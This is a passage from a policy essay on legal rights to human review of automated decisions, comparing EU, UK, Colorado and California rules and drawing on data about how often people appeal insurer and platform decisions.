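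These results fit the idea that people value a hearing for its own sake, but there are other possible explanations. Respondents knew only that a human would look again after a rejection, not how well the appeal worked. They may have suspected that an employer with a bad system would also run a bad appeal, so that the greater need for correction and the smaller chance of getting it cancelled out. Or they may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate. Perhaps they counted each system's attractive features without working out how those features combine. Nearly all of them (92%) noticed that the error rate varied, but they may not have used it to work out what an appeal was worth. The value they placed on an audit didn't change with the error rate either, even though an audit gives nobody a hearing.

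Choosing an appeal on a screen is also different from using one, because the choice took no effort in the experiment, while a real appeal takes effort and may fail. Respondents had to pick one of the two systems, and they came from Prolific, an online panel that doesn't represent job seekers in general. Applicants' real choices between human and AI interviewers are better evidence of what people do. Even a real application may be weak evidence that the applicant accepts the use of AI in hiring. On five-point scales, respondents rated their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring at 3.24 on average, but rated those employers' right to decide this way at only 2.85.

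If the preferences are genuine, they only partly support a right to trigger review. Respondents most wanted a human to make the initial decision, which would not itself give applicants a right to request review. But they valued an appeal at least as much when a human was already involved as when the AI decided alone. Under the UK rules described earlier, meaningful human involvement removes the right to human intervention, so an applicant there could lose the kind of appeal that these job seekers valued.

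### Whether the listener has to be human

Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, found that people thought less of identical assessments when they attributed them to an algorithm. Whether the reviewer is human seems to matter less once people can contest the result. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people about a loan decision and found that the chance to contest it made the procedure seem fairer, but found no evidence that human oversight did. Wang and colleagues suggest that their result differs because the human in their study made the decision, whereas the one in the loan study only supervised.

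*What's the Appeal?* (2022), an older paper by Henrietta Lyons and three co-authors, reached a similar conclusion to the loan study. Rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of review than about who carried it out. The paper came out before ChatGPT, and people's opinions of software reviewers may have changed in either direction since.

People may also want a human for reasons that have little to do with respect. Lyons, Miller and Velloso (2023) propose in *Algorithmic Decisions, Desire for Control, and the Preference for Human Review* that people expect a human to be easier to influence. In their online study, people with a stronger desire for control over their lives had a stronger preference for human review. This is Thibaut and Walker's explanation again, and it is a poor basis for a right, because a reviewer who gives in to persuasive people is a worse reviewer. Participants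 also valued interaction because it ensured understanding, which is a better reason.

The preference for humans is also not universal. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) reports that people often preferred an algorithm, especially when it offered practical benefits. Relative costs and benefits affected their choices more than relative accuracy did, and they tended to stay with whichever decision-maker was the default. It is hard to treat denying a preference as an insult if a discount or a default setting can reverse that preference.

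In 2020 Huq described an automated decision as seemingly impermeable to the reasons a person might offer, but a language model can now read an applicant's letter and answer it point by point. If a hearing matters because someone's reasons get considered, software may be able to provide one. But better models won't help if a hearing matters because another person acknowledges the applicant as an equal, as Lind and Tyler's account suggests.

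### Huq's case against the right

Huq examines decisions by the state, such as those about bail and welfare, and concludes that no general principle supports a right to a human decision. He discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was refused housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when a person made the effort to investigate. Huq finds the story troubling but doubts that it justifies the right.

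Huq thinks a machine may often show people more respect than a human does, contrary to what defenders of human hearings assume. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, someone may have to expose their failings to a powerful stranger who decides in a hurry and may dislike them. Users of Woebot, a therapy chatbot, reportedly found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged. Huq suggests software might spare welfare claimants some of the stigma they now face.

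Huq also doubts that people need a human to explain the decision. Court proceedings already baffle many defendants, and software can help explain other software. His example is the explanation method LIME, but Freiesleben and colleagues have since shown that LIME can't tell people whether *their own* refusal was wrong. Apart from explanation, Huq sees little reason for a human hearing except an "aesthetic preference about the manner in which one interacts with state actors", which the next generation may not share.

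Someone might want a human reviewer because only a human can make an exception. Huq replies that mercy is discretionary, so nobody has a right to it. That is true, but a person can have a right to ask for something without having a right to get it, as a prisoner does when petitioning for a pardon. Huq's point about fixed rules is harder to answer. If the law makes a benefit depend on a closed list of facts, a claimant's other reasons can't change the result, however sympathetic the listener is. A hearing then helps only if the decision got one of those facts wrong.

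Huq also warns that wealth, education or social class may be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of their cases. He would prefer a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which would focus effort on the training data and the whole system. On this view, the important question about Taylor is whether a flawed system classified her, and a mistake in her case doesn't by itself show that anyone wronged her. That may be a sensible way to allocate a budget, but it is hard to defend to Taylor, who could have told an official what was wrong.

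Huq admits he may not be able to fully answer one version of the hearing argument. The legal scholar T. R. S. Allan bases the law's moral claim to a citizen's allegiance partly on the citizen's participation as a responsible equal. Huq finds this unconvincing as a general matter but offers no competing theory of state legitimacy. If Allan is right, a benefits office owes people a hearing for a reason that doesn't apply to a lender, which makes no claim to its customers' allegiance.

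### A hearing that never changes anything

A thought experiment can separate feeling heard from getting a better decision. In the earlier example, the lender's software turns down 100,000 applicants, 10,000 of them wrongly. Suppose the lender now gives each of the 9,500 people who appeal a long conversation with a patient member of staff and a thoughtful personal letter afterwards. They all say that they felt heard, but the lender never changes a refusal.

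This procedure makes appellants feel respected, but it leaves 5,000 of them without a loan they should have had. The ordinary review in the earlier example would have given loans to 4,500 of those people. The appellants feel respected because they believe, wrongly, that what they said could make a difference. Being satisfied with the hearing also gives them less reason to go to a regulator or a court, so the lender's mistakes are less likely to be corrected.

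Suppose the lender tells people beforehand that the conversation can't affect the result. Folger's and Lind's findings suggest that some would still value it, and the lender would deceive nobody. But the conversation wouldn't be a review, so the lender would still owe one to anyone entitled to it.

Now suppose that the software is always right and the staff have full authority to overrule it. Again no refusal ever changes, but this time the hearing isn't empty, because a good reason would have changed the decision if anyone had had one. Respect therefore seems to require a reviewer who is open to persuasion, whatever the number of reversals. The ICO's draft sets a similar condition, that there must be a real possibility of changing the decision. Reversal rates alone can't distinguish the two cases, since both are zero. An auditor could tell them apart by slipping some plainly wrong refusals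 in among the appeals and checking whether the staff correct them.

A lender could instead hear no applicants and run every refusal through a second model that corrects 4,500 mistakes and adds none. A wrongly refused applicant would have good reason to prefer this lender to the one that only listens. But the other 5,500 people would still be wrongly refused, with no way to tell the lender.

A hearing can't make up for failing to correct errors, but it may be worth having where correction alone wouldn't justify the cost. Once the lender's improved model gets only 1% of refusals wrong, ordinary review adds more errors than it removes, so on accuracy alone the lender should stop offering it. If the lender owes applicants a hearing, it can keep offering review under the stricter overturn standard, which lets staff reverse a refusal only on documentary proof. Review then does more good than harm,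 and applicants can still reach someone who can change the result. Each appeal still costs 30 euros, which seems small when someone may lose a home but large for a refused store card.

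## Which decisions carry a legal right to human review

Legislators generally reserve the right to human review for decisions that matter a good deal to the person affected. Their laws differ on four points: which decisions they cover, how automated a decision must be, what the person affected must do, and what the deployer must do in response. The table compares the main rules in the EU, the UK and two American states as of December 2026.

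| Rule | Decisions covered | Automation needed | What the person must do | What the deployer owes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (EU) | Those with legal or similarly significant effects | Solely automated | Nothing, for the prohibition; ask, where an exception applies | No such decision outside the exceptions; human intervention on request |
| UK GDPR, Article 22C | The same | Solely automated | Ask | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, a way to contest |
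| Digital Services Act, Article 20 (EU) | Online platforms' decisions on content and accounts | None | Complain | A reasoned answer that software alone did not decide |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 (EU) | The same | None | Choose an outside dispute body | Cooperation in good faith, but the result is not binding |
| Platform Work Directive, Articles 10 and 11 (EU) | Those affecting platform workers | Taken or supported by an automated system | Ask for a review | A written reply within two weeks; a human decision on any suspension |
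| Colorado's automated decisions act | Adverse outcomes, for example in hiring | An automated output contributed | Ask for correction or reconsideration | Human review, under rules still in draft |
| California's privacy rules | Jobs, credit, housing, education, health care | No real human involvement | Opt out, or appeal if the business offers that instead | A decision without the system, or human review |
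| California's SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal at work | Primarily automated | Nothing, for the human check; ask, for a description of the data | Human corroboration beforehand, but no appeal |

### A prohibition with a right inside it

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects or affects them about as seriously. This normally includes refusing someone a loan but not choosing which advertisement to show them.

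An organisation may still fully automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. If a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list human intervention among them. Someone's right to human review of a tax assessment made by software may therefore depend on national law.

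The phrase "right not to be subject" in Article 22 left it unclear whether a person had to object before an organisation was in breach. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can breach even if nobody objects. Article 22 also gives people a right to human intervention, but they have to invoke it, and they need it only when an exception to the prohibition applies.

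### What the prohibition did in the Uber case

In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber 824,990,000 euros for breaking the prohibition and for telling drivers too little about automated decisions, according to the EDPB. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers about events between 2018 and 2022, and went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Uber has stopped the practices but has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

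*Uber fined 825 million euros over automated suspensions* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Uber's software temporarily suspended drivers it flagged for possibly taking detours to raise the fare or accepting trips they didn't intend to complete. The authority found that the software also permanently removed some drivers with low customer ratings. Uber replied that it had never automated permanent deactivations and that the temporary suspensions were usually brief.

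On the authority's reading, Uber committed an offence even if a suspension was justified and the driver had never asked for a human decision and been refused. Drivers who really had taken detours were also entitled to a human decision.

If the GDPR had contained only a right to request review, the authority would have had to examine whether Uber told drivers about the right and how it answered those who used it. A driver suspended for two days might have been back at work before anyone replied. Uber could have complied even if almost nobody requested a review, as long as the process for requesting one worked and drivers knew about it.

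A practical weakness of the prohibition, however, is that someone has to enforce it. The fine came four years after the last of the incidents and eight years after the first. It amounts to about 4.8 million euros for each driver who complained, but the drivers receive none of it and would have to claim damages separately. For a driver who needs to work, a right to human review within a month is more useful than a fine many years later.

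### Permission with safeguards in the UK

The UK had the same Article 22 until February 2026, when four new articles, 22A to 22D, replaced it. They generally allow an organisation to make significant decisions by software alone if it provides safeguards. Article 22C, quoted in the ICO's draft guidance, lists four safeguards: information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention and a way to contest the result. The ICO accepts that a person may use the last three together when they challenge a decision.

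The information has to be specific to the person. For a refused loan, the ICO suggests saying what data the system processed, what period the data covered and which risk factors the system identified. The organisation should also keep a record of how the human reviewed the case.

Under these rules, a platform in Manchester that suspends drivers by software for low ratings breaks the law only if the safeguards are missing or don't work. Uber might have lost under these rules too, since the Dutch authority also found that it had not informed drivers properly. But a platform that told every driver about the suspension and answered every request could keep suspending drivers this way, whereas in the EU it would still need one of the three exceptions.

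The UK has kept a prohibition for sensitive data. Under Article 22B, an organisation needs explicit consent, or a substantial public interest recognised in law, before it can let software alone make a significant decision using data such as health records or biometric data that identifies a person. A face check like Manjang's would probably fall under this stricter rule.

### The attempt to loosen Article 22

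In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 to move EU law part of the way towards the British position. The change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that amends many digital laws. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Commission expects the package to save businesses up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029.

The important change was to the contract exception. At present, a lender whose staff could easily decide on loans will struggle to show that full automation is "necessary" for the contract. The Commission's text would have applied the exception even if a human could have made the decision. The lender could then have automated every loan decision, leaving applicants to ask for human review afterwards.

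AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on fully automated decisions. The proposed wording would have kept the ban, since it still allowed such decisions only in listed cases. But most important consumer decisions involve a contract, and the proposal would have left little of the ban in place for those.

National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council of the EU, soon rejected the proposed change to Article 22. In February 2026, the Council received a revised draft, its *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026). According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, this draft deleted the change and the recital explaining it. Negotiations continued for months, and a June draft, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament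 and of the Council* (2026), still altered fourteen articles of the GDPR.

EU governments agreed their position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, published the next day, describes changes on sensitive data, AI training and cookies, but mentions none to Article 22. The European Parliament had not yet agreed its position, which it must do before talks between the institutions can begin. *Ranking*, by the Austrian privacy group noyb, covers more than 1,000 amendments that members of the Parliament had tabled on the GDPR and the related ePrivacy rules.

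Article 22 still applies as the EU first enacted it. The Commission's version is still formally under consideration, and the Parliament could revive it, but governments would then have to accept a change they removed in February.

Another part of the omnibus could give organisations a new ground for refusing requests for review or charging for them. The GDPR already allows both if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". The Council's first draft added requests that the organisation can show were made with an abusive intention. EDRi notes that this provision affects the rights in Articles 15 to 22, which include human intervention, and wants the law to state that a request isn't abusive merely because the person gives no reason for it. Without that statement, a cautious deployer might start asking for reasons, which would raise the standard for triggering a review without any change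 to Article 22.

A separate omnibus regulation, on the EU's AI Act, became law in July 2026. According to Rijo, it postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring, to December 2027. Those duties include human oversight of the system, but they don't entitle a rejected applicant to have a human review the rejection.

### Complaints about online platforms

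The EU's Digital Services Act covers decisions by online platforms to remove or demote content, suspend accounts or cut off payments because a user's content is illegal or breaks the platform's terms. Article 20 gives users at least six months to complain, free of charge, whether software or a moderator made the decision. Small companies are mostly exempt.

A platform can moderate posts entirely by software. The restriction on automation applies only to complaints about moderation decisions, which the platform must resolve under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means".

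The DSA's rule on complaints may protect users less than it seems to. It requires staff to supervise the decisions, but a platform might argue that one employee can supervise software that drafts a thousand rejections a day. The DSA covers more cases than the UK's rules on human intervention, but it is less specific about what the human has to do.

Article 20 also helps some third parties, since a person who reports a post can complain if the platform leaves it up. Appeals usually don't correct wrong approvals, and this partly fills that gap. After a warning, the platform may stop processing complaints from people who frequently submit manifestly unfounded ones.

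Under Article 21, a user can also take the dispute to an independent body that a national regulator has certified. This gives the user a reviewer who doesn't share the platform's interests, which is necessary for an appeal to be worth anything in Shavell's model. The platform usually pays, and the user pays little or nothing. The body normally has 90 days to decide, but its decision doesn't bind the platform.

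### Platform workers

Couriers and drivers in the EU get stronger rights under the Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. Article 10 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. Article 11, headed "Human review", lets the worker challenge decisions that an automated system made or supported.

The worker can ask for an explanation and discuss it with a contact person with the training and authority for the role. For serious decisions, such as a suspension or a refusal to pay, the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker requests a review, the platform must send a precise written reply within two weeks. If the decision violated the worker's rights, the platform must correct the decision or, if that isn't possible, pay compensation.

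These rules cover self-employed people as well as employees. They also combine the two approaches in the Uber case, requiring a human to decide on the suspension and letting the driver ask for a review afterwards. Unlike the GDPR, they give a right to a review even when a human made the first decision and software only supported it.

The directive binds governments, so a worker generally can't enforce it against a private company until national law contains the same right. In a country that missed the deadline, a suspended courier may have to rely on the GDPR for some time.

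### Colorado's unfinished rules

Colorado was one of the earlier American states to legislate on human review of AI decisions. Its 2024 AI law provided for an appeal with human review "if technically feasible" for consequential decisions in areas such as employment, lending, housing and health care. The state has since passed the Automated Decision-Making Technology and Chatbot Safety Act, and its Department of Law published an interim draft of the rules on 6 October 2026.

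How useful the right to review will be depends on details that the rules have not yet settled. Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment on the draft by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas. A rejected job applicant can't do much if the employer says only that it considered "employment information". If the employer says that its records show four months of relevant experience and the job requires twelve, the applicant can check the record or argue that the employer left out a job.

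Thornhill also asks the state to protect people from avoidable harm while a review is pending, to require that reviewers have authority to change the decision, and to make deployers keep records of what the reviewer considered. Colorado had not adopted these proposals when Thornhill filed the comment on 24 October. Protection during the review matters because the other rules barely address it, and a correct reversal after a month does not help an applicant much if the job has gone to someone else.

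### California's opt-out and its exceptions

California has two sets of rules, and only one offers an appeal. The state's privacy agency adopted regulations in 2025 under the California Consumer Privacy Act, and businesses that use automated decision-making technology must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover significant decisions about credit, housing, education, health care and jobs, including suspension and dismissal.

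The basic right is to opt out by telling the business not to use the technology for a significant decision about oneself. None of the European rules offers this right in this form. The business does not have to offer the opt-out if it lets people appeal to a human reviewer. The reviewer must understand the system's output, consider what the person sends in, and have authority to change the decision.

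The business chooses whether to offer an opt-out or an appeal. An opt-out requires it to keep a second way of deciding for anyone who wants it. An appeal requires staff time only when someone objects to an unfavorable decision, so most businesses will probably prefer to offer appeals. In the job seekers' experiment by Wang and colleagues, respondents valued the two almost equally, which suggests that people lose little when they get an appeal instead of an opt-out, if the appeal works as promised.

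Hiring has a further exception. An employer does not have to offer the opt-out or the appeal if it uses the system only to assess whether applicants can do the work, and the system works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. An applicant rejected by the software may therefore have no right to human review, even though hiring is one of the decisions the regulations name.

### What SB 947 gives workers

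Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act, on 30 September 2026. From 1 July 2027, an employer in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If it relies primarily on such a system, it must have a human corroborate the decision. If that person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it.

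The signed text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), requires human review before the decision but gives the worker no appeal afterwards. The employer must send the worker a written notice saying that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output. The notice must also include contact details for a human who can give more information, and the worker can then ask for a description of their own data that the system used. The text does not require the employer to hear the worker's side, reconsider the decision or answer an objection.

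The corroboration may be weak, because the reviewer may use the data that produced the output instead of other evidence, such as personnel files or interviews with witnesses. Suppose a warehouse system recommends dismissing a packer because her scanner was idle for 90 minutes. A reviewer could corroborate the output by finding the 90 minutes in the log. If a supervisor had sent her to help on another floor, the log wouldn't show it. Nobody has to ask her, so she would learn what the system had recorded about her only after losing the job.

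An earlier version would have gone further by requiring that a human reviewer conduct an "independent investigation", according to an analysis by the California Legislature. It also covered "deactivation", the usual word for removing a driver from an app, while the final duties refer only to discipline and termination.

Enforcement is also weaker than in the Uber case. The penalty is $500 per violation, so an employer that committed one violation against each of 171 workers would owe $85,500. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the law. Workers can't sue under it, as the law professor Robin Feldman points out in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). But the Commissioner can order temporary relief during an investigation, which might keep someone in work.

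### How a signature can remove the right

The European and British data protection rules apply only to decisions that software makes alone, so a deployer can try to avoid them by having an employee quickly approve each decision. The platform described earlier, which suspends 10,000 drivers' accounts a month, would need about 56 hours of staff time a month if an employee spent 20 seconds approving each suspension. At 15 minutes each, which might be enough to read the file, it would need 2,500 hours. If the 20-second approval counts as a human decision, the drivers lose the prohibition in the EU and the right to human intervention in the UK, and gain almost nothing from the approval.

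In 2019, the researcher Ben Wagner used the term "quasi-automation" for automated decisions that a human rubber-stamps, according to SmarterArticles. He warned that rules for purely automated decisions don't apply to them. The same article cites a letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that its productivity system "automatically generates any warnings or terminations" without input from supervisors. Amazon responded that supervisors could override the system, but that power doesn't help a dismissed worker if no supervisor looks at the case.

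Courts and regulators have tried to stop organisations from escaping Article 22 of the GDPR by inventing human involvement. European data protection authorities have long said that invented involvement doesn't count, and that the person reviewing the decision must have the authority and competence to change it. UK law now says expressly that the involvement must be meaningful. It also lets ministers define "meaningful" by regulation, so a later government could make the test easier or harder to pass.

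In the SCHUFA case, SCHUFA calculated a credit score and a bank decided on the loan. SCHUFA could say that it had not refused anybody, and the bank could say that a human had made the decision. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The score therefore falls under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs off on the decision, as long as the employee nearly always follows the score.

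The driver whose suspension someone approved in 20 seconds has probably kept the legal right to human intervention, because the approval wasn't meaningful, but this is hard to prove. The driver sees only a message saying that a member of staff reviewed the account, while the platform knows how long the employee spent, what was on the screen and how often staff disagree with the software. Manjang faced the same problem when Uber said that a human had checked his face.

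SB 947's rules on proof are better than its rules on review. Once somebody shows that an employer used an automated system in a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met the law's requirements. The records Thornhill proposes for Colorado would serve a similar purpose, particularly if they showed what the reviewer looked at and when.

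Following SB 947 may also remove a worker's rights under California's privacy regulations. From July 2027, an employer that follows SB 947 will have a human corroborate each dismissal that rests primarily on software. The privacy regulations apply only if the business decides without human involvement. They define human involvement as requiring a person who can interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. If the corroborating employee meets this definition, the regulations stop applying, and the worker loses the opt-out or appeal they would have provided. SB 947 preserves the privacy regulations, but it doesn't extend them to decisions that a human has reviewed.

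The Platform Work Directive covers decisions that software "supported", so a platform can't avoid review by having a person sign off. If legislators used that wording for every lender and employer, it would cover far more decisions, because most lenders and employers now consult software at some stage. Legislators could limit the number by confining the right to the most serious outcomes, such as losing a job or a home. The directive already makes this kind of distinction by requiring a human to decide on suspensions but not on every shift.

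## Who asks for review, who opts out and who does neither

Most legal rights to human review begin with a request, so their effect depends on how many people ask. Uptake, the share of people who request review, would measure this directly, but insurers and platforms publish counts of decisions and appeals. Someone who loses five posts appears in those counts five times. Rates calculated from them are therefore shares of decisions, which can differ considerably from shares of people.

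### Refused treatment in American health insurance

Some of the best figures come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which about 33 million older and disabled Americans get their public health insurance. Nearly all members need their insurer's approval in advance (prior authorisation) for some services, such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. In *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), the health-policy organisation KFF analysed insurers' returns to the government and found that they refused 4.1 million requests in 2024, in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed about 470,000 of those refusals (11.5%) and left more than 3.6 million unchallenged.

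The rate rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, then seems to have stopped rising. About a quarter of the refusals in 2024 were partial. For example, an insurer might approve ten of fourteen therapy sessions, and the patient may not think the other four are worth an appeal.

The share of refusals that are appealed also varies between insurers, from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors. These doctors may settle disagreements with the insurer informally, or they may be less inclined to challenge it.

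Appeal rates also vary by type of service. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, requires prior authorisation for only a few services. In 2022 patients and providers appealed 6.4% of its 72,000 refusals. The rate was 19.6% for non-emergency ambulance transport and 1.5% for medical equipment such as artificial limbs and powered wheelchairs. Patients seem unlikely to care so much less about a wheelchair. An ambulance company that carries the same patient several times a week has a lot of income at stake, which may explain part of the gap.

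Doctors file many of the appeals in Medicare Advantage, so 11.5% probably overstates how often patients themselves ask for review, though KFF doesn't give separate figures for the two groups. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the published figures don't separate the refusals it produced from those made by people. A bill before Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or deny with such technology.

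In 2025, six large insurers with 69% of all Medicare Advantage members refused 12% of standard prior authorization requests and 10% of urgent ones, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). The 12% is not directly comparable with the 7.7% that all insurers refused in 2024, because KFF weighted the large insurers' rates by enrolment, not by number of requests. Insurers reversed 67% of the standard refusals that were appealed.

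Nobody can calculate uptake from these newer figures, because the federal rule behind them requires insurers to publish the percentage of appeals that succeed but not the number of appeals. An insurer that publishes 0% may have rejected every appeal or received none. The government has proposed making the counts compulsory.

### Complaints to online platforms

The complaint channel under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) handles far more cases. *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, a tally of the reports that very large platforms must publish, counts 45.3 million complaints that the platforms decided in the second half of 2025. This excludes 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes. The exact total may be off, since the tally's figures for individual services add up to only about 41 million. The scale is plausible, though, because the European Commission's *Two years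 of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) gives 165 million appealed decisions over two years, or about 41 million per half-year.

Platforms must also record each decision to restrict content or an account, and the reasons for it, in a public database. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*, collected 630 million entries from the eight largest social platforms for the same six months. Dividing one total by the other gives an uptake of about 7%, but the totals don't cover the same decisions.

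At least 3.2 million of the complaints went to Google Shopping, SHEIN and Amazon, which are not among the eight. Others came from people who had reported a post and objected when the platform left it up. Leaving a post up restricts nobody, so it produces no entry in the database. Facebook received about 2.8 million such complaints in the first half of 2025.

The database's figures also differ from those in the platforms' own reports. TikTok logged 169 million decisions taken on its own initiative to enforce its rules, but its report lists 259 million. The 15.4 million complaints it received amount to 9% of the smaller number and 6% of the larger. Pinterest logged another 169 million decisions, more than a quarter of the whole database, typically about a year after the user had posted the item. Few people are likely to notice, let alone contest, the loss of a picture they pinned a year ago,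 and those decisions lower the average complaint rate.

Figures from a single platform are more informative. Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) sorts decisions and complaints in the first half of 2025 by the rule Facebook applied. Meta warns that some of the complaints may concern earlier decisions, so the complaint rates are approximate.

| Facebook's decision | Decisions | Complaints | Complaints per 100 decisions |
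|---|---|---|---|
| All unpaid posts and similar content removed | 23,800,120 | 2,253,559 | 9.5 |
| Of these, removed as spam | 10,943,611 | 389,031 | 3.6 |
| Of these, removed as hateful conduct | 923,388 | 197,216 | 21.4 |
| Of these, removed as bullying or harassment | 1,355,744 | 312,166 | 23.0 |
| Marketplace listings removed | 10,088,825 | 141,491 | 1.4 |
| Accounts closed for "account integrity" | 106,327,442 | 2,840,573 | 2.7 |
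| Accounts closed for any other reason | 2,415,989 | 961,755 | 39.8 |

"Account integrity" includes fake accounts, and software alone made 97% of the closures in that category. Someone who opens thousands of accounts has little reason to contest each closure. When Facebook closed accounts for other reasons, there were about 40 complaints per 100 closures. The rate for all account closures was 3.5%, which is not typical of either group. A low rate may just mean that a platform caught many spammers. People who lose something they value seem to complain quite often if they can easily see a button for it.

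Few users go further when a platform rejects their complaint. They took 14,989 disputes to the independent bodies that Article 21 of the DSA provides for, roughly one for every 1,800 rejected complaints. This count comes from the platforms and probably misses many attempts. For example, Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body that covers Facebook, Instagram, Threads, TikTok, YouTube and Pinterest, contacts a platform only after checking that a dispute falls within its remit. Its *Transparency Report* counts more than 24,000 disputes between April 2025 and March 2026, of which 12,400 were eligible. At User Rights, a similar body in Berlin, 4,281 of 8,749 cases were inadmissible, according to *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* by Eder, Russo and colleagues, two of whom work there. About half of the disputes that reach these two bodies therefore get no decision from them.

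The Appeals Centre received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025. In 44% of the year's eligible disputes, people wanted an account back, and in 16% they wanted their own content restored. In another 39% they wanted the platform to take down something that broke its rules, usually somebody else's post, and many of these disputes came from campaigning organisations. Only eight eligible disputes concerned Pinterest, which joined the scheme in September 2025.

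### Choosing a human in advance

Only people who have lost something have a reason to appeal, but everybody can opt out. An opt-out rate therefore has a different denominator.

*Voice AI in Firms* (2025), by Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel, reports a field experiment with about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. The researchers randomly assigned applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those given the choice, 78% chose the AI and 22% the human.

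In the field experiment, human recruiters decided whom to hire, whoever had conducted the interview. The 22% therefore measures demand for a human interviewer and is little guide to demand for a human decision-maker. The finding may not conflict with the survey by Wang and colleagues, in which job seekers strongly preferred systems with a human in the decision. Applicants may be content to talk to software as long as a person reads the result. An AI interviewer can also be available at any hour, which matters to someone with a job or children.

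Fewer people refuse a machine when refusing takes effort. Delta Air Lines reported in 2018 that less than 2% of passengers at its international terminal in Atlanta opted out of face scans. Those passengers had to speak up in a queue, with a flight to catch, whereas each applicant in the experiment had to pick one interviewer or the other. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because airport face scans check identity and don't decide who gets a job. Still, a low opt-out rate may show little more than people's tendency to accept the default. Businesses in California that offer an opt-out starting in January 2027 could see very different rates depending on whether they ask every customer to choose or put a link at the bottom of a page.

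### Why people do not ask

Some people don't know that they can ask for review. Lyons and colleagues describe a survey by Sarah Myers West of 519 social media users about content moderation, in which 230 had appealed and 245 had chosen not to. Some of those who chose not to appeal said they didn't know how, and others said they didn't expect a reply. Nearly half of those who had decided either way had appealed, far above the complaint rates on most platforms, perhaps because people who were bothered by a moderation decision are more likely to answer such a survey.

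Users who know about a platform's own complaint form may still not have heard of the outside dispute bodies, although the DSA requires platforms to tell users about them. The Appeals Centre called dispute settlement "Europe's best-kept-secret", according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, and said in its later report that platforms had made no progress in telling users. In July 2025 a network of dispute bodies asked TikTok to improve its notices. TikTok expected to make changes by the end of the year, but had not answered a reminder sent in December.

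Others know about the channel but expect to lose, which is reasonable on Meta's platforms. Eder and colleagues report that complainants at User Rights eventually got what they wanted 69% of the time against TikTok and less than 7% of the time against Meta's platforms, which need not follow an outside body's decision. These figures include cases where the platform gave way early and cases where it carried out a decision in the complainant's favour. Suppose getting an account back is worth 200 euros to its owner and a dispute takes 20 euros' worth of time. The dispute is worth 138 euros at a 69% chance of success and 14 euros at 7%, so a sensible person would bring it against TikTok but not against Meta, however clear the mistake.

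Users may also gain little from a formal win. Appeals Centre Europe made more than 10,200 decisions in the year, and 72% were default decisions, which it makes in the user's favour when the platform doesn't send the disputed content. Meta supplied content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about suspended Facebook and Instagram accounts. The Centre says it hears every week from users who feel the process has let them down. Medicare Advantage patients have much less reason for pessimism, since more than 80% of appeals in 2024 succeeded at least partly, though patients who don't appeal may have weaker cases.

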